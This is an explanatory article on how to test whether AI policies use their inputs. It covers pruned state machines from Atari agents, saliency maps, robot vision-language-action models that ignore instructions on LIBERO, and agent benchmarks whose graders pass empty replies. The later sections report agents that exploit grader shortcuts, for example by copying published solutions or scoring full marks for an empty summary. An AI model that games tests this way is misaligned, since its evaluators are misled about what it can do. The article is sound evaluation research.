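The pruned Breakout machines scored exactly 758 and 763, as before, which is a little surprising because even a small change in the paddle's movements can send the ball elsewhere. This suggests that many of the removed branches led to the same button presses. At those branches, the network's memory depended on the screen, but its actions may not have. In Ms. Pac-Man, at least some of the removed branches must have led to different button presses, because pruning changed the score.

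The Bowling result for R2D2 is weak evidence. Danesh and colleagues write that R2D2 outperformed the earlier training algorithm in every game, but scores of 18 and 19 are far below the 60 points of their other Bowling machines. They are also below the 30 points that the best constant action earned in the 2012 baselines.

### Tasks in which some choices survived

Functional pruning would be useless as a test if it removed every branch from every machine, so the researchers also tried it on three simple control tasks with random elements, where a fixed list of actions shouldn't do well.

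In CartPole, the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. One machine had six decision points, and pruning left two. At one, the agent pushes left until the pole's rotation speed rises above a positive threshold, then switches to the other. There it pushes right, and both the speed and the angle of the pole determine when it switches back. This intuitive way to balance a pole depends on observations.

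In Acrobot, two linked rods hang from a pivot, and a motor at the joint between them has to swing the lower one up to a given height. The pruned machine turns the motor one way until the lower rod can't rise any further, then turns it the other way to add to the pull of gravity. It builds up momentum by alternating between these two states. Pruning lowered the score slightly, within the tolerance.

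Lunar Lander kept 184 of 195 decision points with one pair of bottlenecks and 230 with the other pair, again with a small loss. At the first decision point, the agent chooses which engine to fire based on its horizontal and vertical speed. At most later ones, its distance from the ground matters most.

These results show that the procedure keeps branches that an agent needs. Randomness may not be the only reason for the difference from Atari, because the control tasks also use a few numbers as input instead of an image and have much smaller bottlenecks. A cleaner comparison would use the same Atari games with and without randomness.

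### How much pruning proves in a deterministic game

Danesh and colleagues argue that the Atari result was not inevitable, even though, by the replay argument, each of these networks had an open-loop copy with the same score. The networks had not learned such a copy, they say, since most of the machines had branches that depended on the screen. The researchers had expected these branches to serve a more general way of playing, but found that they served no purpose.

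The reply works better for some games than for others. The objection seems right for a Boxing machine with no decision points. Even a network that followed its opponent's every move would see the same pictures and make the same moves in every run of a deterministic game. If its memory code never repeated, the recording would be a single chain in which each state had one successor. The machine would then count as open-loop and pruning would remove nothing, although the network might have reacted well to a different opponent.

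Pruning is more informative where the machine returns to an earlier state and sometimes leaves it by a different branch. The replay argument guarantees that the network's original list of actions can be copied, but not that the machine can take the same branch every time without losing points, because this may produce a new list. The original Pong machine switched between loops, while the pruned one repeated a single loop and could have lost points by doing so. The replay argument also does not imply that all 102 choices in Space Invaders were unnecessary.

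The test covers only situations that arise in the standard game, so neither the full machine nor the pruned one shows what the network would do if somebody nudged the ball. The Atari results are good evidence that these scores did not depend on the choices the researchers removed, but much weaker evidence that the networks could not have responded to a change in the game.

Games with randomness could have been more informative, but the method did not produce clear machines there. The researchers report that the sequences of states from different episodes overlapped a little, but most of the other states appeared in only one episode. They suggest that either their method is inadequate or the networks store many fixed patterns and follow whichever best matches the current picture.

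If the second explanation is correct, these networks would still use observations to select which pattern to follow. They would respond to their environment, though perhaps badly in situations unlike any they had stored. They would also differ from the Brute, which needed an exact match with its history.

### Why an attention map can mislead

Before these pruning experiments, the usual way to find out what an Atari agent used was to make a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the picture that affect the network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring a small region of the current frame and measuring how much the output changed. If $\pi_u(I)$ is the list of numbers from which the network calculates its action probabilities, and $I'$ is the sequence of frames with the blur added, the saliency of the region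 is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

This measures a kind of dependence that may not be useful. The numbers can change without changing the most likely action, and the action can change without affecting the score. Danesh and colleagues warn that maps of this kind can lead people to see a strategy where there is none. Two of those colleagues, Koul and Fern, also co-wrote the paper they criticize.

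In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues saw the map highlight a particular alien shortly before the agent shot at it, and they inferred a sophisticated aiming strategy. The later Space Invaders machine kept its score with every choice removed. This shows that a network can earn a good score in this game without needing to choose its shots by looking at the screen, but it doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two papers used different networks.

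The maps weren't always misleading. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their Pong agent almost entirely ignored the ball while it lined up its kill shot, and concluded that it was exploiting the game's determinism and had overfitted to its opponent. Someone who only watched the agent play would probably have missed this. The state machine later showed something close to it in another network.

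Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how researchers support such interpretations. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested some interpretations using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state directly. In Breakout, the map often highlights a gap in the bricks, which people had taken to mean that the agent aims at the gap. If so, the highlight should move with the gap when the wall moves sideways. The highlight weakened when they moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved it right, so the agent's response depended heavily on where the gap was.

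The second test used the maze game Amidar, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible explanation was that the agent had learned a lookup table from score to action, which would let it use the score as a clock in a deterministic game. This solution would be hollow even though it needs the screen, because the agent would read the score to find its place in a memorised sequence and ignore the enemies.

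Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as holding it fixed or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's rewards changed, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The saliency map therefore didn't show which changes would reduce rewards the most. The lower rewards fit the clock explanation but don't prove it, since a network might also play badly because it has never seen such numbers at that point in a game.

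In a third test, Atrey and colleagues checked whether enemies become more salient as they approach the player, which had seemed obvious from watching the maps. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. The researchers conclude that saliency maps can suggest explanations but can't confirm them. Their agents had no recurrent memory, and they caution that repeated changes during a game would not work well on recurrent agents, which can memorise.

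Another Pong experiment shows why a plausible map still needs testing. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a DQN agent whose maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected if the agent were trying to send the ball past its opponent. The agent easily beat the opponent in the normal game but could not return the ball once the researchers made the opponent invisible. Its actions depended on the screen, but apparently not in the way the maps suggested.

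### Later attempts to validate saliency maps

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that Atrey and colleagues relied on manual inspection both to form their hypotheses and to check them. They used automated tests to compare five ways of making saliency maps for DQN agents on four games. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps made with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended less on the output layer than maps made with a similar method that covers regions instead of blurring them. This is a bad sign for the blurring method, because its maps are supposed to explain the network's decisions.

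In another test, they hid the whole picture and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the map was right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. This is a better check than asking people whether the map looks convincing, but the objection from functional pruning still applies. In Pong, a map could correctly identify the pixels that made the network choose one loop over another, even though the choice would make no difference to the score.

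Researchers still use the maps. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists them as one of three main categories in its area. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that researchers have used them mainly as exploratory tools and have rarely tested interpretations of them by experiment. It proposes using them more systematically to study patterns of attention.

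Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that nobody can fully check a map without knowing the true mechanism it is meant to explain. They rebuilt the Atari console so that gradient-based explanation methods can run on the console itself. The rebuilt console's memory and screen exactly match those of a reference emulator in all 64 supported games. Researchers can now test whether an explanation method correctly traces, for instance, how a joystick movement changes the picture. But only the console's mechanism is known, so a method that explains it correctly might still fail on a network that plays the games.

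Another approach is to vary the games. *Understanding RL Vision* studies an agent for CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The researchers edited the network based on their analysis of it, then checked which hazards made the edited agents fail. Like functional pruning, this tests an explanation by checking how edits based on it affect play. They also propose that networks are easier to interpret when trained in more diverse environments. The stochastic Atari experiments seem to be evidence against this, since their state machines were harder to read, but random variation within one game may not be the kind of diversity the researchers mean.

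## Robot policies that pass without using the instruction

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the butter and place it in the basket", into movements of a robot arm. They can respond to the images without following the instruction. Most start out as models that handle pictures and text, then learn to imitate recorded demonstrations of robot tasks. OpenVLA divides each dimension of the arm's movement into 256 levels and outputs a level the way a language model outputs a word. π0 and π0.5, from another family, output continuous movements.

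A robot policy that takes images and a written instruction may depend on one and not the other. On the most popular benchmark for these policies, many need the images but can do most of the tasks without the instruction.

### How much the scene gives away

The benchmark is LIBERO, a simulation in which an arm handles groceries, bowls and other kitchen items. It has 40 tasks in four suites of ten, and researchers usually run each task 50 times. As Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out in *LIBERO-PRO*, each task combines an instruction $l$ and an environment with a success predicate $G$, a rule that returns 1 if the current state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. An episode of at most $H$ steps succeeds if

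$$G(s_t, l) = 1 \quad \text{for some } t \in \{0, \dots, H\}$$

Zhou and colleagues object that the tests barely differ from the training tasks. Each test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and success predicate as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions change, and by too little for a person to see. A robot that has memorised 40 motions and can tell from the scene which one to use doesn't need the instruction.

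*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains that whether the scene reveals the task depends on the LIBERO suite. In LIBERO-Spatial, the ten tasks have the same goal and differ only in where things start, so the instruction is redundant. In LIBERO-Object, each target comes with its own set of other objects, so a robot that recognises the set can work out the target. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction tells them apart.

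A robot policy's success score shows that it uses the instruction only if the score is higher than the best one possible without the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from the input to three trained models in *When Vision Overrides Language*. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
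| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0 | Given | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| π0 | Removed | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT does as well without the instruction as with it. A policy can reach 98.2% on this suite without language, so a score of 98% is no evidence that a model uses language.

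On LIBERO-Goal, by contrast, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeed about one time in ten without the instruction, which is the rate a robot would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. A robot that attempted several tasks per episode could do better, because completing the right task at any point counts as success, but it would have to complete nearly all ten to reach 98%. The normal scores on this suite are therefore good evidence that the models use the instruction.

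π0's low scores may only mean that it performs poorly when given an empty instruction. They don't show that the other suites require language, since OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on them without it.

LIBERO also requires little general knowledge. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy whose visual network started from random weights, so it could learn about images only from the robot demonstrations. The policy still scored 84.4%.

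### Two harder versions of LIBERO

In October 2025, two groups published altered versions of the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on 50 episodes per task. All three scored above 90% on the standard tasks and close to zero when the objects' positions or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded in 38% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal after the objects were moved, while the other two scored zero.

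Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, averaged the π0.5 results over the four suites. The model fell from 96.9% on standard LIBERO to 20.8% when objects swapped positions and to 0.75% when it had to do a different task in a familiar scene. Its average over four kinds of change, these two plus reworded instructions and restyled objects, was 53.3%. If that is a plain average, the model must have scored about 96% on the last two. (Zhou and colleagues write in their introduction that the models are severely sensitive to paraphrases, which is hard to square with this and with their own results section.)

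The other version is LIBERO-Plus, by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), who tested ten models under seven kinds of change. They altered the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the layout of objects, and they added noise to the images. The final benchmark has 10,030 tasks. These are some of their first results, as success rates in per cent:

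| Model | Standard | Camera | Arm | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Changing the camera or the arm's starting position lowered scores by about 60 points on average across all ten models. Rewording the instruction lowered them by only 25 points, less than any other change except a new background.

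### Replacing the goal

Fei and colleagues doubted that the small loss from new wording showed that the robots understood language. They had used a language model to rewrite the instructions, so that "Push the plate to the front of the stove", for instance, became a request to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards the cooking area. The plate still has to go to the same place. A robot that understands the new sentence and a robot that ignores every sentence will both push it there, so a high score doesn't distinguish them.

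A low score is only slightly more informative. OpenVLA lost 50 points, so its actions depend on the words. But the strange words may have disrupted it, much as a noisy sensor disrupted the SAC walker that didn't need the sensor.

Next they left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO-Object, so its success there could not have come from reading the instruction. Fei and colleagues report that the blank instruction significantly hurt performance only on LIBERO-Long, whereas Fang and colleagues found the large drop on LIBERO-Goal. Fang and colleagues' result makes more sense, because the LIBERO-Goal scene gives no clue to the task. It also fits what Fei and colleagues found when they reworded the instructions: OpenVLA-OFT kept 87.0% on LIBERO-Long but only 53.2% on LIBERO-Goal.

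In their most telling test, they left the scenes in LIBERO-Object tasks unchanged but rewrote both the instruction and the success predicate to name another object already there. Success rates fell almost to zero, especially steeply for OpenVLA-OFT. In nearly all the episodes they examined, the robot carried out the original task. When asked for butter, it put the alphabet soup in the basket. When asked for tomato sauce in a different scene, it fetched the butter, and when asked for milk, it fetched the cream cheese.

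The near-zero score alone could mean that the model understood "tomato sauce" but had never practised reaching for the sauce in that spot. In that case, we would expect the arm to head for the sauce and fumble, but the robots competently delivered the wrong item. In these examples, the robots also ignored butter when asked for it and fetched it unasked, so the model could pick up butter, at least in the scene where it had practised doing so.

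Suppose a policy ignores the instruction $l$, and a test replaces $l$ with $l'$ and judges success against $l'$. If $l'$ describes the same result, the policy acts as before and its success rate doesn't change. If $l'$ describes a result that the old motion doesn't achieve, its success rate is zero. So only a test that makes a different action correct can reveal useful dependence on the instruction. Rewording is still worth testing, since owners phrase things differently, but it measures whether the robot handles unfamiliar phrasing.

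(In LIBERO-PRO, the formula for a changed task keeps the old instruction and changes only the success predicate. This is presumably a slip, because a robot that obeyed the instruction would then fail.)

Zhou and colleagues also replaced an instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the robot still went for the salad dressing. This is weaker evidence than goal replacement because no response to "xxx" is correct, although most owners would probably prefer that the robot not move.

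In another of their tests, the robot could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. This failure is harder to interpret because the robot might have misread the instruction, or it might have had no practice at starting the second task from where the first one ended.

### What the robots do respond to

Fei and colleagues conclude that almost all the models ignore instructions, but the LIBERO-Goal results are evidence against a sweeping version of that claim. They also conclude that some models execute a memorised trajectory without relying on visual feedback. This claim needs qualifying too, because the models clearly use their cameras.

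When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. The models had never had to act on black frames, which weakens the test. In a milder version, they blacked out only the camera that views the whole scene and left the one on the robot's wrist working. Three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time, so the wrist camera's view was enough for many episodes.

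The camera results also show that the models' actions depended on the pictures. Moving the camera doesn't move the butter, so the correct motion stays the same, and a fixed sequence of movements would keep its score. The models' scores collapsed. But a network could use each picture only to find its place in a memorised motion, as the Amidar agent may have used the displayed score, and a new viewpoint would disrupt that too.

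OpenVLA-OFT's score of 83.2% on LIBERO-Spatial without an instruction is better evidence that a policy's success depends on what it observes. The ten tasks differ only in how the objects are arranged, and without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT could only have identified the arrangement from its cameras. But it may have needed very little from them. A policy could recognise the arrangement from the first image and then run one of ten stored motions.

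To test how much the arm adjusts to an object's position, Zhou and colleagues gradually moved the target away from its usual place. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell sharply to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 kept succeeding until about 0.4. Beyond that, the arm reached for the old location. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, the gripper closed on air where the bottle normally stood. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup.

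The policy therefore depends only partly on its inputs. It uses the pictures to select a routine and may use them to make small corrections, and the instruction affects its behavior mainly when the scene fits several familiar tasks.

Replaying the movements from one successful demonstration of each task in its 50 standard test episodes would help measure how much the pictures contribute once an episode has begun. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Fei and colleagues report this simple baseline, though both groups accuse the models of memorising motions. Since the starting positions hardly vary, the replay might do well on many tasks. If it did, the models' scores on those tasks would be no evidence that the models use the pictures as they move.

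Fei and colleagues did replay recorded movements, but to make more training data. They reran LIBERO's demonstrations in scenes with new backgrounds, lighting or extra objects, and kept the more than 20,000 runs that succeeded, so replay clearly works often in altered scenes. But they don't give the share of attempts that failed, and the replays may have begun from the recorded starting positions, which would make them easier than the standard test.

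### Goal replacement on other models

Fang and colleagues repeated the goal-replacement test on a larger scale. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks that each assign a new but feasible instruction to a LIBERO scene. Some of the new targets had appeared only in the background during training, and others were objects the models had not seen in training on LIBERO. The researchers counted how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and how often the robot completed the task. They made the same counts for the task the robot had practised in that scene. Fei and colleagues had judged this by looking at episodes.

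| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the old target | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Counting how often the robot touches the requested object separates failures to follow the instruction from failures of skill. In the suite where the new targets were background objects, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of episodes but completed the task in 34.4%. The completion rate alone therefore understates how much π0 responds to language.

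The models also seem to steer the arm toward the old target. When Fang and colleagues removed that target from the scene and kept the new instruction, the three models' average success rate rose from 20% to 40%. Part of this gain could come from a less cluttered table.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives a less extreme result. Its tests on OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 kept the starting state fixed and swapped in the instruction for another task possible in the same scene. In one set of results for LIBERO-Object, the policy completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. The instruction evidently affected what the robot did, since it no longer completed the usual task in most episodes, but it completed neither task more often than it completed the requested one.

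These percentages depend heavily on which new goals the researchers choose. For π0.5, the success rate on new tasks was 0.75% in LIBERO-PRO and 13.2% in LIBERO-CF. The choice of instructions matters too. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested whether models ignore language by negating, deleting or swapping the instruction, and acknowledges that these tests are very basic. It suggests that requests involving several objects, such as picking up a red cup and putting it behind a blue bowl, would provide stronger evidence.

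### Why the scene wins, and a way to amplify the instruction

Fang and colleagues explain the failures with Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of an action into two factors:

$$\Pr(\text{action} \mid \text{scene, instruction}) \;\propto\; \Pr(\text{action} \mid \text{scene}) \times \Pr(\text{instruction} \mid \text{scene, action})$$

The first factor is how likely the action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. If every demonstration in a scene is of the same task, the first factor is enough to identify the right motion. Training the model to imitate the demonstrations then does little to teach it the second factor, and when a new instruction conflicts with the scene, the model usually acts according to the scene.

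They also propose a remedy that requires no change to the model. At each decision, they compute the action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and exaggerate the difference by a factor $\omega$:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

The term in brackets measures how much the instruction changes the action. If the model ignores the instruction, the term is zero and no value of $\omega$ will help. Consistent with this, the method raised π0.5's success rate on requested tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, but OpenVLA-OFT's only from 0.4% to 0.9%.

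A second version, which takes $a_{\text{uncond}}$ from a separate network trained without instructions, brought π0.5 to 21.7%. It also cut π0.5's completion rate on the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, so completions of the old task fell by much more than successes on the new one rose.

### Whether varied training restores dependence

Fei and colleagues used their replayed demonstrations to train OpenVLA-OFT further. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changes to the arm's starting position.

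The way they made the data explains much of this. A replayed demonstration has the same movements as the original, and only the pictures or words paired with them differ. The model learns to produce one motion in response to many more pictures. That helps when the camera moves, particularly since the new training angles were only 5 degrees from those in the test. It helps much less when the arm starts somewhere else and has to move differently. The researchers also left out scenes with the target in a new position because they couldn't generate reliable demonstrations for them.

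So this training seems mostly to have widened the range of conditions in which a memorised motion works. A goal-replacement test of the retrained model is needed to show whether it follows instructions any better, but they report none.

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026), from October, presents a model that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as which action to take. It scores 98.2% on standard LIBERO, and its reported total on LIBERO-Plus is 87.8%, including 96.2% when the arm starts in a new position. The arm has to move differently in that case, so this is a real advance on the models of 2025. But it scores only 60.9% under camera changes and 58.4% under layout changes. (The total is also hard to reconcile with its parts. Weighting the seven scores by the number of tasks in LIBERO-Plus gives about 83%, which is below the 85.7% that the same table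 lists for π0.5.)

Policies with similar scores on the standard LIBERO benchmark can differ widely on LIBERO-Plus. Yu and colleagues trained one policy that scored 97.5% on LIBERO and 55.6% on a sample of LIBERO-Plus, and another that scored 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% on the sample. LIBERO-Plus tests language only by rewording instructions, so even a perfect score on it would not show whether the robot would fetch the butter when asked.

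Tang and colleagues report the most encouraging result on that question. They trained a general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters on LIBERO, using reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Before each movement, the model processes the camera images and reasons in words about where the arm should go next. It scores 74.4% on standard LIBERO, well below π0.5's 96.9%. On LIBERO-Plus, which keeps the original task, its score drops by 12.2 points and π0.5's by 11.2. But on LIBERO-PRO's new tasks in familiar scenes, the reasoning model succeeds 57.4% of the time, compared with 0.75% for π0.5.

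Both models trained on the same LIBERO tasks, so the repetition of the same few instructions in each scene can't fully explain π0.5's failure. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitation may have caused it, and that their model keeps its original ability to read an instruction and learns to act on it. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, pretraining and how they control the arm, and the π0.5 scores come from other groups' tests. The new model relies on long reasoning, and its success rate on standard LIBERO drops to 21.9% when it reasons briefly. This reasoning is slow, taking about four seconds per movement even on fast hardware.

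A cleaner comparison would change only one model's training. *CounterAlign* (2026) is closer to this, since it trains π0.5 itself with added counterfactual supervision and tests it on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks, among others.

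## Graders that pass empty or canned work

Some tests of language-model agents pass an agent that does nothing, whereas a robot arm in LIBERO has to move something to pass a task. Language-model agents write code, search the web or operate a company's software, and their results, such as a changed database or a patch to a program, are hard to mark. The tests therefore need a grader, a program that decides whether the result is right, and a grader can accept results that took no work.

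### Three ways to grade an agent

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected 17 widely used agent benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmark developers. The checklist covers two conditions. A benchmark has outcome validity if passing the grader means that the agent completed the task. It has task validity if agents can complete the task when, and only when, they have the ability it is meant to test. Of the ten benchmarks they examined closely, seven lacked outcome validity and seven lacked task validity.

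A state-matching grader compares the final state of a database, website or set of files with the state that correct work would produce. If the correct state is the same as the starting state, an agent that changes nothing passes.

Graders usually check code with unit tests, which feed sample inputs to the agent's program and check the outputs. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu(x), which returns x if x is positive and zero otherwise. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero passes every test, just as an agent that always moves right succeeds in a corridor whose goal is always at the right end. A real case is KernelBench, where agents write programs for graphics processors. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but never the input's shape or memory layout, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs marked correct by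 31 percentage points.

Other benchmarks use a script that searches the agent's reply for the right answer or uses another language model to judge it. A script that searches only for a phrase will pass a reply that lists every possible answer. In WebArena, where agents use websites, some questions have no answer, and the judging model accepted empty replies to them. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, inflated scores by 32.5% because its script searched the database's log for signs of an attack without checking that the attack had worked.

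Graders can also be too strict. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 browser tasks broke because the live websites they relied on had changed.

### Scoring 38% by doing nothing

In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer-service clerk for an airline or a shop, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has a set of rules to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks from a later version, gives the reward as a product of two conditions. If $D_{\text{end}}$ is the database at the end of the conversation and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the database after a reference list of correct actions, then

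$$r = \mathbf{1}[D_{\text{end}} = D_{\text{ref}}] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent told the customer every required fact}]$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the reference list contains no changes and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the initial database. If the task also has no required facts, both conditions hold before the customer writes anything.

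Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the retail tasks. This agent is an open-loop policy because it does the same thing whatever the customer writes, so the best open-loop score on the airline tasks is at least 38%.

They also point out that an agent could pass another 2% of the airline tasks by printing the entire database, because the grader for those tasks only searches the reply for a piece of text. That agent isn't open-loop, since its output depends on what the database contains. But it ignores the customer, so passing those tasks doesn't show that it can do customer service.

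The silent agent scored 38%, better than the 35% that Zhu and colleagues list for an agent based on the language model GPT-4o. This comparison depends on the GPT-4o agent's setup. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) tried four GPT-4o setups on the same tasks, and they scored between 39.6% and 45.2%. It also reports a stricter measure, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds on all five tries. On that measure, the four agents scored between 18% and 30%, while the silent agent would still score 38% because it behaves the same way on every try.

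*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives airline results for 14 language models run in a common setup. At least seven scored below 38%, the score an agent would get by never responding. GPT-5 scored 30%, or 15 tasks, so it failed at least four of the 19 tasks that an unresponsive agent would pass. Presumably it changed bookings that it should have left alone. These tasks are worth keeping because an airline would want to know about such mistakes, but the grader can't distinguish an agent that refuses a request from one that never responds.

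Scores above 38% are also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 54% on that leaderboard, or 27 tasks. Its success rate on the 31 tasks that required a change could be anywhere from 26% (8 tasks), if it passed all 19 no-change tasks, to 87% (27 tasks), if it failed all 19. The true rate is probably closer to 26%, but readers can't determine it without separate results for the two groups of tasks.

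τ-bench's database comparison is deterministic, but on a task that requires no database changes, a pass is not evidence of understanding, and there are no actions to carry out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) nevertheless calls the comparison a "rigorous, deterministic evaluation criterion" that captures whether the agent understood the task and carried out the correct actions.

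One item on the checklist calls for a state complex enough that trivial changes are unlikely to match it. That wouldn't help here, since an agent that changes nothing gets every field right even in a large database. A better check would require the agent to tell the customer something specific, such as why the ticket can't be changed. Another option is to pair each forbidden request with an almost identical permitted one, so that an agent that does nothing fails half the time.

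### What has changed in τ-bench

The benchmark has had two successors, τ²-bench and τ³-Bench. Sierra, the company that makes the benchmark, describes fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks in its announcement of *𝜏³-Bench*. The fixes correct wrong reference actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the grading. Outside audits, including one by Amazon, prompted many of them.

*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the October 2025 and March 2026 releases, and in both the airline grader checks the database and the required facts. A silent agent therefore still passes any airline task with no expected change and no required fact. But the March release also edited some of the tasks, so the share of such tasks may no longer be 38%. Finding the current share would require running the silent agent again.

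The retail tasks changed more. The March release adds a second check to 112 of them, where a language model judges the conversation against written statements about what should have happened. Only 40 of those 112 tasks have any statements, so the second check tests nothing on the other 72.

For τ²-bench, Sierra also built a generator that assembles tasks from small steps, such as switching a phone's mobile data on or off. Every completed task leaves a measurable change, so an agent that does nothing should fail if the grader checks for that change. However, such tasks can't test whether an agent refuses when it should.

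According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, and the group now offers a version with the other 26. Its reasons for leaving tasks out include wrong answer keys, answers that break the airline's own rules, and dates in the past, but not that an agent could pass them by saying nothing.

### Checking that a task needs its information

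Benchmark developers can also screen out such tasks before release. In *DolphinBench*, Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) did this for a test of whether agents remember earlier conversations. In one task, a user who once mentioned liking Blue Bottle coffee asks the agent to order a small latte, and the agent has to pick the right café.

They ran an agent on each of the 600 tasks four times, twice with the relevant old messages and twice without them. They kept a task only if the agent passed both times with the messages and failed both times without them. Withholding the customer's request in τ-bench would similarly catch the no-change tasks, because an agent without a request would probably leave the database alone and pass.

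Two failures are fairly weak evidence that no agent can pass a task without the information. An agent that guesses right 20% of the time fails twice in a row 64% of the time. All four runs also used the same model, so a different model might guess better.

### Full marks for an empty summary

In a task from WildClawBench, a benchmark of long practical jobs, an agent had to summarise a chapter of a book. It opened the file containing the chapter, then stopped without writing anything. The harness, the software that runs the agent and scores the result, included a check for valid submissions. This check rejected the empty summary, but the harness still gave it full marks.

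Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, published this case in July as part of an audit of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. For each run they had a trace, a record of the agent's messages and actions, along with its submission and its score. A language model, GPT-5.5, examined this material for evidence of three things: that the benchmark had left a shortcut open, that the agent had used it, and that the score overstated the agent's ability as a result. Where a fair comparison existed, they also measured how much the shortcut was worth:

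$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

The first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. For the empty summary, $G$ is 1.00, the largest value possible on a scale from 0 to 1. The suggested remedy is to make the score depend on the validity check.

Their results add up to 431 runs with a confirmed problem, or 18%. This isn't an estimate of how often benchmarks fail, because for five of the benchmarks, including WildClawBench, they looked only at runs that already seemed suspicious. The rates also vary widely. Five of the test suites had no confirmed problems, while Frontier Science, a set of research questions, had them in 331 of 494 passing runs, mostly because agents had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution.

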